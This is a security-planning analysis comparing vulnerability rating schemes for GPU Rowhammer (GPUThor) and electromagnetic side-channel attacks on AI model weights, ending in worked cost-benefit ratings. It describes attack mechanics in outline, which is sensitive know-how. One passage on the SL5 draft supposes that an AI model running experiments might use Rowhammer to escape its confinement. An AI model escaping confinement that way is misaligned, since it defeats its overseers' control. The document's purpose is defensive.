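Existing schemes differ mainly in how they treat an attack that nobody has reported in use. GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack that gets past error correction on an NVIDIA workstation card, doesn't qualify for the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst who leaves the field for real-world exploitation blank gives GPUThor the same score it would get if it were already in use. Both rules suit the decisions they were designed to support, which are mostly about what software to patch first, but choosing hardware to protect a model's weights for years is a different kind of decision.

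### Lists of what attackers have done

The US non-profit MITRE keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the ATT&CK team reads published reports of real attacks and matches the behaviour in them to techniques. Even a convincing laboratory paper doesn't count as evidence for this purpose.

But ATT&CK's techniques are broad. One is exploiting a software flaw to gain higher privileges, which intruders do all the time. An analyst could reasonably file GPUThor there because it has the same result. This works for a team that hunts intruders, since someone with root access behaves much the same however they got it. In a feasibility rating, however, thousands of ordinary exploits would make Rowhammer look well proven. RAND's broad attack vectors have the same weakness.

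CISA's catalogue lists individual flaws, so this problem doesn't arise. An entry needs an official identifier, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines exploitation as somebody running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract intruders. Security research, published proofs of concept and scanning for vulnerable machines don't count. How easy a flaw is to exploit doesn't affect whether CISA lists it.

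A single clumsy attempt against a decoy could therefore meet the evidence test, while a demonstration in which researchers gained root on four models of card does not. That test is reasonable for a list of flaws that are causing harm now, because many flaws with public exploit code have never been exploited. However, an entry on the list shows only that attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

GPUThor fails an earlier test, which requires an official identifier (a CVE number). OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, told its members that GPUThor has none. Some Rowhammer attacks on ordinary memory do have one, such as Blacksmith (CVE-2021-42114), so the lack of a number is weak evidence about how dangerous an attack is. Even if a gang used GPUThor, CISA couldn't list it until somebody assigned a number. The lack of a patch would be less of an obstacle, because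 CISA accepts removal as a remedy for products that can't be updated.

### Labels for the strength of the evidence

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a "technique maturity" label, added that September, with three values:

- feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting
- demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system
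- realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident involving an AI-enabled system

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE added a filter in 2026 that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The filter's labels correspond closely to proof of concept, realistic demonstration and observed use, and none covers a purely theoretical attack.

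GPUThor would be rated "feasible" because the researchers weren't attacking an AI system, and the card they attacked with ECC on was their own. The cards are real products, though, which is an argument for "demonstrated". GPUHammer would have received the same label in 2025, when ECC still stopped the attack. A planner who watched only for a change of label would therefore have missed the most important development between the two, which is that an attack now works with ECC on.

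EMB3D, MITRE's threat model for embedded devices, gives each threat one of four grades. The top grade, "observed adversarial technique", requires a reputable report of attackers using the threat against embedded devices or critical infrastructure. The bottom grade, "theoretic", covers untested ideas, but also attacks that need a computer that doesn't exist yet, rely on unclear assumptions about the attacker's access, or work only inconsistently in a particular test set-up.

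The grade just below the top, "known exploitable weakness", is for cases where attackers have exploited the same weakness in other environments, such as office computers or phones. AI companies could use a grade like this, because there are very few publicly known thefts of model weights but many of other data. Hahn and colleagues require the match to be with a specific, technology-dependent type of weakness, so an analyst can't cite just any privilege escalation as evidence for Rowhammer.

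For a proof of concept, EMB3D requires all of the following:

- the attack has its intended effect on a realistic target
- somebody has shown that an attacker can obtain the necessary information
- somebody has shown that the assumptions about the environment, people's actions and other events are reasonable
- there is material to back up the claim, such as a video, published code or full documentation

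GPUThor meets these conditions, though some versions meet them better than others. With ECC on, an attacker needs to know when the card has silently corrected a flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found that an attacker can detect a correction by timing a program, which took 7.6 milliseconds when a correction happened instead of the usual 4.5. The version that uses double errors meets the conditions less well, because Lin and colleagues only assumed that an attacker could find the right place in the operating system's memory.

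The researchers also made their search easier by rewriting settings on the card so that it wouldn't retire rows with uncorrectable errors. An ordinary user would need another way to get around row retirement, and the researchers found two. One is to cause enough errors to use up the eight spare rows in a memory bank, so that the card can no longer replace faulty rows. This took 18 hours. The other is the quieter four-day search for the component flips. Without these two methods, a strict reader of EMB3D could have objected that the attack depended on access the attacker wouldn't have.

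Under the same conditions, *BarraCUDA*, which recovered weights from Jetson boards, would get two different grades. It is arguably a proof of concept against a device that a thief can buy and open, but theoretic against a frontier developer's cluster, because nobody has shown that an attacker could separate the signals of many busy chips or know their inputs. A planner who records only "weights recovered by electromagnetic probe: proof of concept" leaves out the target, which determines the grade.

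### Combining theory and evidence

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a method for prioritizing techniques using both kinds of information. An analyst counts how many of seven "theory" factors and six "evidence" factors apply to a technique, then places it on a grid.

The guide's worked example is stealing patient data from a medical device over Bluetooth. Researchers had published attack code for a set of Bluetooth flaws called SweynTooth, and the technique met six of the seven theory factors. It met only one of the five evidence factors considered in the example, because groups that attack healthcare had generally ignored Bluetooth. The grid therefore gave a well-demonstrated attack with little record of use a medium priority.

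GPUThor would get a similar score. A paper describes it, a laboratory has demonstrated it, and public exploit code exists at least for its predecessor GPUBreach. It would also threaten a critical asset if the targeted GPU were in a machine with access to the weights. It would then have four theory factors and no evidence factors, or six theory factors if the machine were a choke point in both the company's system diagram and its analysis of possible attacks.

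However, three of the seven theory factors measure how important the target is. An attack that someone has only suggested in a paper can score four out of seven, the same as GPUThor's lower score, if it threatens a critical asset at two choke points. The guide lets analysts weight the factors differently, and anyone using it for hardware attacks should probably count importance separately.

The evidence factors cause a different problem, because three of the six count only campaigns within the last 90 days or flaws disclosed within the last 30. The guide uses these limits to keep old information from inflating scores, which works well for criminal campaigns. But a spy agency's operation may become public decades later, if at all, and by then it is too old to count.

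### Scores and deadlines

CVSS scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has a field called exploit maturity. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* describes it as measuring the likelihood of an attack, based on the state of exploit techniques, the availability of code and any exploitation in the wild. The field's three informative values are "attacked", "proof of concept" and "unreported".

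An analyst can also leave the field undefined. The specification text reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* treats an undefined field as "attacked", because analysts should assume the worst when they lack reliable information. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published by FIRST, which owns CVSS, applies the same principle to all the threat and environmental fields. New information about exploitation can therefore lower the default score but not raise it.

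The rule is cautious, and it gives people a reason to look for evidence. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether attackers are using the flaw or nobody filled in the field. If one team leaves the field blank for GPUThor and another enters "proof of concept", the second team may get a lower score for the same attack, despite doing more work. Planners should compare CVSS scores only after checking that people filled in this field the same way.

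The definitions also depend on more than the strength of the demonstration. "Attacked" can apply without any reported attack if somebody has a toolkit, even a private one, that makes exploitation easier. "Unreported" requires that no exploit code is publicly known. A strict analyst would have had to call the attack "unreported" until the release of GPUThor's code, which The Next Web expected on 15 November, even though anyone could read how the researchers had gained root.

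Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision, such as deferring a fix or making it immediately. It has three exploitation states: none, public proof of concept and active. An analyst who finds no evidence of exploitation and no public proof of concept chooses "none", the most favourable state, whereas the CVSS default is the least favourable. GPUThor would count as a public proof of concept, and the decision would then depend on factors such as how exposed the machine is and how much damage an attack would do.

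US federal agencies now use a similar approach. In June, CISA (2026) ordered them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Instead, they ask whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether it gives full control. If all four answers are yes, agencies have three days to fix the flaw, CyberScoop reports. For the most serious flaws, they must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

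For GPUThor on an engineer's workstation, only the question about full control gets a clear yes. Automation is less clear, because much of the attack can run unattended once it starts, but the attacker first has to get onto the machine. An internal flaw that nobody is exploiting and nobody can automate waits for the next planned upgrade, according to Heaton (2026), in *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead*. For most software that might mean a few weeks, but the researchers say that a complete fix for GPUThor requires new hardware, so the wait could last several years, until the graphics card is replaced. An administrator can turn on ECC and the IOMMU in an afternoon, and shouldn't wait for the upgrade to do it.

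### Forecasts of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days, so it can give a high score to a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. It scores only flaws with CVE numbers, so GPUThor gets no forecast, which is different from a forecast of zero.

Spectre, Meltdown and Blacksmith have CVE numbers, so a planner can look up their forecasts. Comparing those forecasts with the record of attacks would help the planner little, because most of that record comes from network sensors, which would probably miss attacks like these. A low forecast could match an empty record because both missed the same attacks. A high forecast with no confirmed victim wouldn't show that the model was wrong either, because one flaw is too small a sample to test a probability.

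The 30-day period suits patching, but a graphics card may stay in use for five years, or about 61 such periods. If the periods are independent, a 0.5% chance in each comes to 26% over five years, and a 1% chance comes to 46%. These figures are rough, because real forecasts change from day to day. They also cover exploitation of anyone anywhere, and the chance for one particular company would be much lower. Even so, a planner shouldn't use a low 30-day figure in a hardware decision without adjusting it for the longer period.

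### GPUThor under each scheme

The results below assume that the exploit code is public and that no real attack has been reported.

| Scheme | Effect of having no observed use | Result for GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Keeps a technique off the list | Nothing to list for Rowhammer itself, but a broad technique covers its effect |
| CISA's catalogue | Keeps a flaw off the list | Not eligible; it also lacks a CVE number |
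| ATLAS | Limits the label to "feasible" or "demonstrated" | Feasible |
| EMB3D | Rules out the top grade | Proof of concept |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense's grid | Lowers the evidence count | Four to six of seven theory factors, no evidence factors; roughly medium priority |
| CVSS 4.0 | Lowers the score, but only if the analyst fills in the field | Proof of concept; scored as attacked if left blank |
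| SSVC | Leads to "none" or "public proof of concept" | Public proof of concept |
| CISA's 2026 directive | Usually allows more time | Next planned upgrade, for an internal workstation |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System | No fixed effect, since it forecasts future use | No score without a CVE number |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because several of them measure different things. One result is blank only because there is no CVE number, which would also keep the vulnerability out of CISA's catalogue even after a real attack.

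### Patch queues and hardware purchases

A patching team has more flaws than it has time to fix, so moving one up the queue delays others. Observed use is a good way to decide which to fix first. If the team wrongly puts off an unexploited flaw, it can usually correct the mistake within days of the first reported attack.

Somebody buying hardware can't react that fast. Suppose that after an attack's first public victim, a company that remains vulnerable has a 1% chance per month (an invented number) of becoming another. A company that patches in three days has a risk of about 0.1%, while one that takes two years to replace its graphics cards has a risk of about 21%. Both figures assume that the first victim is public, which is a poor assumption for attacks by states.

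Of these schemes, EMB3D suits hardware purchases best. It includes threats that nobody has used yet because devices stay in service for a long time, which is equally true of a server or a shielded room. Hahn and colleagues also suggest that buyers write the scheme into their contracts by requiring manufacturers to list a device's relevant properties and its built-in protections against each threat. For GPUThor, a buyer could ask about the two memory features that Lin and colleagues recommend, refresh management and per-row activation counting, which help memory chips respond to rows that a program opens too often. A customer can't add these features after delivery. Their effect on graphics cards' speed and memory use is still largely unstudied, so a buyer should ask for measurements too.

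EMB3D is less useful for running the hardware afterwards, because it counts only protections built into the device and excludes measures such as isolating a machine or monitoring its network. A company that owns its servers can do both, and can also keep untrusted programs off its graphics cards. OSG's notice is a better guide. In it, OSG asks sites to list their graphics cards and memory types and to prioritize shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any program they like. OSG also notes that two models previously used in its network, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, have GDDR6 memory, though NVIDIA hasn't confirmed either as vulnerable. OSG could give this advice without a CVE number, a severity score or a known victim.

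Unlike RAND's scheme, none of these schemes gives separate ratings for amateurs, gangs and states. Attack-potential methods, which laboratories use to certify products such as smart cards, come closer because they rate the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires, regardless of whether anyone has seen it used. A planner could compare those requirements with the people, time and money available to each of RAND's classes of attacker, but would still have to judge separately whether attackers in each class would choose the attack.

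## Should an attack be rated lower because nobody has been seen using it?

A lack of reported use should lower an attack's rating only if the attackers in question would probably have used it by now and somebody would probably have noticed. This is often true of criminals and seldom true of states, so a planner who treats every class of attacker alike will get some ratings wrong. A planner could follow roughly four rules, and even the best of them has faults.

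### Four rules and the cases that test them

The strictest rule counts only attacks that investigators have seen in use. It works for stolen passwords, which have many known cases. But a planner following it would have given the chip-and-PIN bypass the lowest score until French banks noticed a gang using it in 2011, and would have ignored forged Microsoft certificates until investigators found the Flame malware.

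Rating attacks by whether they have been seen in use can also make a score too high. Cold War spies used emanations against embassy cipher machines, so emanations count as observed and Rowhammer doesn't. A planner would then rate radio emanations from a modern data centre above Rowhammer on a rented graphics card, although researchers have carried out Rowhammer on that kind of card.

The opposite rule is to count any sound demonstration in full. It would have given the right answer on the bank cards, and there is a good argument for applying it to the strongest states. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the AI safety institute MIRI, assumes almost nothing about the best attackers except that they are bound by the laws of physics. This is sensible when designing a shield, because a weak signal is weak for everyone. But the assumption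 doesn't help with rating an amateur, who is limited by skill and money long before physics matters.

Counting demonstrations in full also ignores the difference between targets. The electromagnetic probe that read weights from a small Jetson board would get the same score against a frontier developer's cluster. The quality of the research isn't a guide to how likely an attack is, either. The paper by Xiao and colleagues on reading a model's structure from several metres away won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Nanowerk (2026), but the award is not evidence that a gang would carry an antenna to a data centre.

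No fixed discount for attacks that nobody has reported in use, such as one point off the rating, would be right for all of them, though it would keep the rating to a single number. By Bayes' rule, a lack of reports can remove nearly all of the suspicion that criminals have used an attack a thousand times, but almost none of the suspicion that a state has used it once.

Discounting a score like RAND's can also make the same deduction twice. The score already includes the attacker's willingness to use the attack, so an expert who gave a 2 because "nobody bothers with this" has already lowered it for that reason. Because of RAND's threshold, a one-point discount removes the countermeasure for an attack scored 2 but changes nothing for one scored 5, and attacks with few recorded uses are the most likely to score 2.

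The remaining rule is to keep three separate entries for each class of attacker:

- feasibility, on the usual scale of 1 to 5, for this class against this target
- the evidence grade, with a note of what the researchers or attackers actually attacked
- confidence, meaning how far one good new test would be likely to move the feasibility score

Under this rule, the absence of reported attacks can lower a class's feasibility score only if attacks of that kind would have become known had they occurred.

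Rowhammer on graphics cards shows why the extra entries are useful. In 2025, a planner whose cards had ECC switched on could reasonably have entered a feasibility of 1, but the confidence entry should have been "low", because all the evidence came from one card. Without the confidence entry, that 1 would have looked the same as the 1 for an attack that many teams had tried and failed to carry out. With it, someone would have had a reason to check the rating again when the April 2026 papers appeared.

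This is the best of the four rules, but it takes more work. RAND's 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacker need 190 scores, and three entries for each would make 570. More importantly, the rule no longer gives planners a single number for selecting countermeasures. Two planners can read "2, proof of concept, low confidence" and reach opposite decisions while both following the rule. Subtracting a point for low confidence would bring back the fixed discount, even though low confidence means the true figure could be higher as well as lower. Planners need another basis for choosing countermeasures, and the obvious one is the consequences of being wrong in each direction.

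### The cost of rating an attack too high

Defences against Spectre are a good example, because they slow down the computing of everyone who runs them. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20 percent* reports, citing a bug report for the Ubuntu operating system, that such defences reduce the computing ability of Intel's graphics processors by up to a fifth. This figure applies to general computing on graphics hardware and isn't an estimate for ordinary processors.

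In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed with Intel to switch these GPU defences off. Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) says the change was likely to arrive in Ubuntu 25.10. According to the statement reproduced in Schneier's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), the core of the operating system already had its own Spectre defences, and anyone running a modified core without them would get a warning. The two security teams therefore thought the extra protection no longer justified the lost speed. Fudzilla reports that the bug report also mentioned that there were no known exploits.

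Schneier agreed with the decision, arguing that the attacks are hard to get working, that they yield little useful data, and that attackers have much easier options. The last argument is weaker for a company that has closed the easier options. But the decision looks sound even without considering the lack of exploits, because another defence covered the same weakness, and Canonical can switch the old one back on with a software update if that turns out to be wrong.

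Defences can be expensive. If a company spends $10 million a year on computing and a defence uses up 20% of the capacity, the company is paying $2 million a year for protection against an attack it may never face. ECC on graphics cards costs less, but some providers still don't want to pay for it. In their GPUBreach work, Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

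Costs are much higher at the highest security level, SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report and is arguing for the programme, so this isn't an opponent's exaggeration. Only a small part of the money would go on protection against emanations or memory faults, but a planner who gives every demonstrated attack a high score will end up asking for most of the SL5 measures.

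### The cost of rating an attack too low

A company that rates an attack too low can usually raise the rating later, but that may be too late. If it waits for the first public victim before building the strongest defences, it remains exposed until then and for about five more years while it builds them, by RAND's estimate.

If a state has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights by some neglected route, its chance of stealing them during five years of construction is nearly 10%. The company can't undo the theft afterwards, however good the new building is, because the thief can keep using the copied weights.

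Waiting for evidence of use before acting is still reasonable for quick measures, such as switching on ECC or no longer letting customers share a card, provided the first use would become public. Waiting is usually a bad policy for slow measures, such as shielding a data centre already full of running machines.

### What SL5 planners and AI developers say

The people planning for SL5 have mostly decided not to wait until attacks are seen in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that brings together decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security specialists. In March 2026 the group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers only requirements with long lead times. It is meant to let AI laboratories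 reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

The draft lists side-channel attacks as a threat. It requires radio shielding for the rooms that hold protected systems, and separate power conditioning so that nobody can learn from the power line what the machines are doing. Systems that process the most important models also need shielded racks, and the accelerators must keep their encryption keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read. Thiergart and colleagues justify these protections by the strength of the attacker and by how long the protections take to build, without relying on a recent case of theft by radio.

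They are less sure how much shielding is enough, including whether the racks need to meet the US National Security Agency's full specification or a reduced one. Without realistic demonstrations, people who agree that the attack belongs on the list may still not know whether to buy the expensive rack or the cheaper one.

The list of threats doesn't name Rowhammer, but one of the draft's rules would make the attack much harder. Inside a "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where machines can read the weights, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may program interactively. An attacker would have to get a hammering program through that review. Elsewhere on the network, AI models may write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review. If those machines have vulnerable cards, a program might try to use Rowhammer to escape its confinement, so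 the planners should probably check which cards they have.

The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. This shows that senior people at both companies took part. But according to the document, being thanked doesn't mean endorsing all of it, so it would be wrong to quote the standard as either company's policy.

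Developers have promised much less, according to Nevo, writing in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework listed no concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These are a critic's summaries, and the companies may have changed their plans since. RAND's measures against emanations start at SL4, so a developer that promises only SL2 is in effect deciding to do nothing special about them.

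As a middle course between building everything and waiting, Nevo also suggests that the US government fund test facilities where specialists try side-channel attacks and break-ins on AI hardware, as well as small prototype data centres before any large ones. Such facilities could produce the realistic demonstrations missing from the record. They would also train people to run a secure site, which is useful whatever the tests show.

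### A rule for deciding

A measure is worth buying when the reduction in the probability of loss, times the size of the loss, is greater than the cost:

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

If losing the weights would cost $1 billion and a measure costs $2 million, the measure is worth buying if it lowers the risk of loss by more than 0.2 percentage points ($2 million divided by $1 billion). A planner doesn't have to know whether it lowers the risk by one point or by five, since both are well above that threshold. Debating a score at length is worthwhile only if the plausible answers fall on both sides of the threshold.

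The reduction $\Delta p$ depends on more than whether the attack is feasible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody tries an attack during the period, a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a measure that would stop half of the successes. The measure lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which passes. But if 70% of the attackers it stops would get the weights by another route, the real reduction is 0.15 points, which fails. An expensive defence against an unusual attack therefore makes more sense after a company has dealt with the ordinary ones.

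Lead time changes the calculation. Let $r$ be the yearly reduction in risk once the measure is working, $T$ the number of years the company needs protection, $\ell$ the years it takes to build, and $w$ the years it waits before starting. Then the measure is worth buying if, roughly,

$$r\,(T-\ell-w)\times L > C$$

Suppose the reduction is 0.1 percentage points a year, protection is needed for the next ten years, and the measure takes five years to build. If the company starts now, it gets five years of protection, worth $5 million, for $2 million. If it waits three years, it only breaks even, and if it waits four, it would do better not to build the measure at all. A company that should have started a measure in 2026 can therefore be right to reject it in 2030.

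A small payment now can keep the choice open. Suppose that leaving space for shielding in the plans of a new building costs $200,000 and would cut the building time from five years to one. If the company later decides to go ahead, it gains four years of protection, worth $4 million. The $200,000 pays for itself if the chance of that decision is at least 5%. The SL5 group aims to be able to switch on protection within six months for much the same reason.

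The loss is usually the weakest number in this calculation. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromised AI system could do. If the harm to everyone came to $20 billion, the threshold for the $2 million measure would fall from 0.2 percentage points to 0.01. A large enough loss figure would justify any measure under this rule, which is the problem Herley describes. A planner with a limited budget can mostly avoid this problem by ranking measures by how much risk each removes per dollar, because that ranking doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

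### A worked rating

The ratings below apply this to Rowhammer on graphics processors and to theft of an encryption key or login by reading electromagnetic leakage. All the scores and percentages are invented to show the reasoning, and nobody should copy them into a real threat model.

The renting company runs a model of a few gigabytes on GDDR6 cards that a cloud provider shares between customers, with ECC off. Its staff work in an ordinary office. The laboratory has its own guarded cluster of accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, and only reviewed code runs there. Its engineers log in to other machines from workstations that have GDDR6 cards with ECC on. Both have closed the easier routes, such as weak passwords.

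Each score represents the chance that one operation makes real progress towards the weights. A score of 1 means below 1%, 2 means 1% to 10%, 3 means 10% to 30%, 4 means 30% to 60%, and 5 means above 60%. Confidence in a score is high if no likely test would change it, medium if one might move it by a point, and low if one might move it by two or more.

To use Rowhammer against the renting company, the attacker first has to get onto the same card. Suppose the provider has 500 cards. An attacker who rents one at a time, 100 times over, has an 18% chance of sharing a card with the company at least once, and renting 20 at a time raises that to 98%. Nobody has shown that the attack works between two customers at a real provider, so the table gives it an even chance of working.

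| GPU Rowhammer | Score | Evidence and confidence | Reasoning | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting company, OC2 | 2 | Proof of concept; medium | 18% to reach the right card, 50% to adapt the public code, 50% that it works between customers: 4.5% | A ready-made tool and a successful test between two customers' accounts would raise it to 3 |
| Renting company, OC4 | 4 | Proof of concept; low | 98% to reach the card, 90% to get the code working, 50% that it works between customers: 44% | The same test would raise it to 5 if it succeeded, and lower it to 1 if it failed convincingly |
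| Renting company, OC5 | 4 | Proof of concept; low | More money hardly helps, because the remaining doubt is about the provider's equipment: about 50% | As for OC4, though a failed test by outsiders would count for less against this class |
| Laboratory, OC2 | 1 | Proof of concept on workstations, theory on the cluster; medium | 2% to get malware onto a suitable workstation, 20% to beat ECC unnoticed, 30% that root access there helps: 0.1% | AI agents that raised the 2% to 20% for an attacker with $10,000 would raise it to 2 |
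| Laboratory, OC4 | 2 | As above; medium | The same steps at 30%, 40% and 40%: about 5% | Taking GDDR6 cards out of machines with useful logins would lower it to 1; bit flips on a current accelerator in normal operation could raise it to 3 |
| Laboratory, OC5 | 3 | As above; low | The same steps at 60%, 70% and 50%: 21%. This class may also have an unpublished method for high-bandwidth memory | Removing the cards, together with repeated failures by strong teams to flip bits in current accelerators, would lower it to 1 |

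The lack of reported attacks hardly affects this table, because criminals have had very little time to use GPUThor's exploit code, which was due out only last month. Normally, the lack of reports would count against the OC2 scores, since criminals who found an easy way to steal from shared cards would repeat it. If a year or two passes and no provider reports a case, a planner could reasonably lower the renting company's OC2 score.

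Turning on ECC would help the renting company much more against an amateur than against a state. An amateur who simply ran the attack would keep crashing the card. Lin and colleagues calculate that this would make a cloud machine unavailable for about five and a half hours a day, and the provider would surely investigate. If ECC cut the chance of a working exploit to 10% for OC2 and 50% for OC4, their scores would fall to 1 and 3. It would be better not to share cards with strangers at all, which the researchers also advise, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

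Key theft by radio depends on different things: getting a receiver close enough, reading a key from the signal, and the stolen key being useful. The chance that the key is useful is assumed to be 50% throughout. The renting company is the easier target because its staff have logins on laptops in an unshielded office, and a spy can rent the room next door.

| Key theft by electromagnetic leakage | Score | Evidence and confidence | Reasoning | What would change the score |
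|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting company, OC2 | 1 | Proof of concept; medium | 50% to get close, but only 2% to read a key from up-to-date equipment: 0.5% | A kit on sale that needs no expertise would raise it to 2 |
| Renting company, OC4 | 3 | Proof of concept on modern equipment, observed use only on old cipher machines; medium | 80% to get close, 30% to read a key: 12% | A test from the next office would raise it to 4 if it worked within days, and lower it to 2 if a month wasn't enough |
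| Renting company, OC5 | 4 | As above; low | 90% to get close, 70% to read a key: about 32% | Failure by a very well-funded team against current laptops would lower it to 2 |
| Laboratory, OC2 | 1 | Theory for this target; high | 1% to get past the guards with a receiver, 2% to read a key: 0.01% | Only a cheap kit that worked from outside the fence would raise it |
| Laboratory, OC4 | 2 | Theory for this target; low | 20% to get close, 20% to pick one machine's signal out of many: 2% | Shielding that passed a proper test would lower it to 1; reading a key from outside the fence would raise it to 4 |
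| Laboratory, OC5 | 3 | Theory for this target; medium | 60% to get close, perhaps by tampering with a delivery, and 50% to read a key: 15% | Failure by a strong team in a faithful copy of the cluster would lower it to 2 |

The lack of reported attacks slightly lowers the OC2 scores here, because the equipment has been cheap for years and no criminal is known to have used it for a theft like this. It doesn't lower the OC4 and OC5 scores, because passive listening leaves so little evidence to report.

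A planner who protects against everything scored above 1 would now treat the renting company's OC2 score of 2 and the laboratory's OC5 score of 3 alike. Under the decision rule, the two are treated differently, and the higher score does not get priority.

Suppose the renting company's model is worth $5 million, renting a whole card costs an extra $10,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that an OC2 attacker tries Rowhammer. If each attempt has a 4.5% chance of success, the yearly chance of theft this way is 0.45%, for an expected loss of $22,500. No later step reduces that chance, because a thief on the same card can copy the weights directly. The company should rent the whole card, which removes nearly all of the risk for less than half the expected loss.

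The laboratory would lose $1 billion if its weights were stolen, and shielded racks would cost $2 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an OC5 operation tries to steal a key by radio while the racks are in use, and a 15% chance that a stolen key leads to the weights, since the thief still has to get a terabyte out of the building. Multiplying these by the 15% from the table gives a risk of about 0.23 percentage points. If shielding removes 80% of that risk, it is worth $1.8 million, slightly less than it costs.

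With a result that close, the laboratory should test before it decides. Suppose it thinks a strong team's test is equally likely to show a 90% or a 10% chance of reading a key, instead of the table's 50%. At 90%, shielding would be worth about $3.2 million, and buying it would gain the laboratory $1.2 million. At 10%, the laboratory would not buy it. The test is therefore worth about $620,000, and the laboratory should pay for it if it costs less than that and finishes before the builders need an answer. A 90% result would leave the feasibility score at 3, so a planner who looked only at the score would see no reason to buy the shielding.
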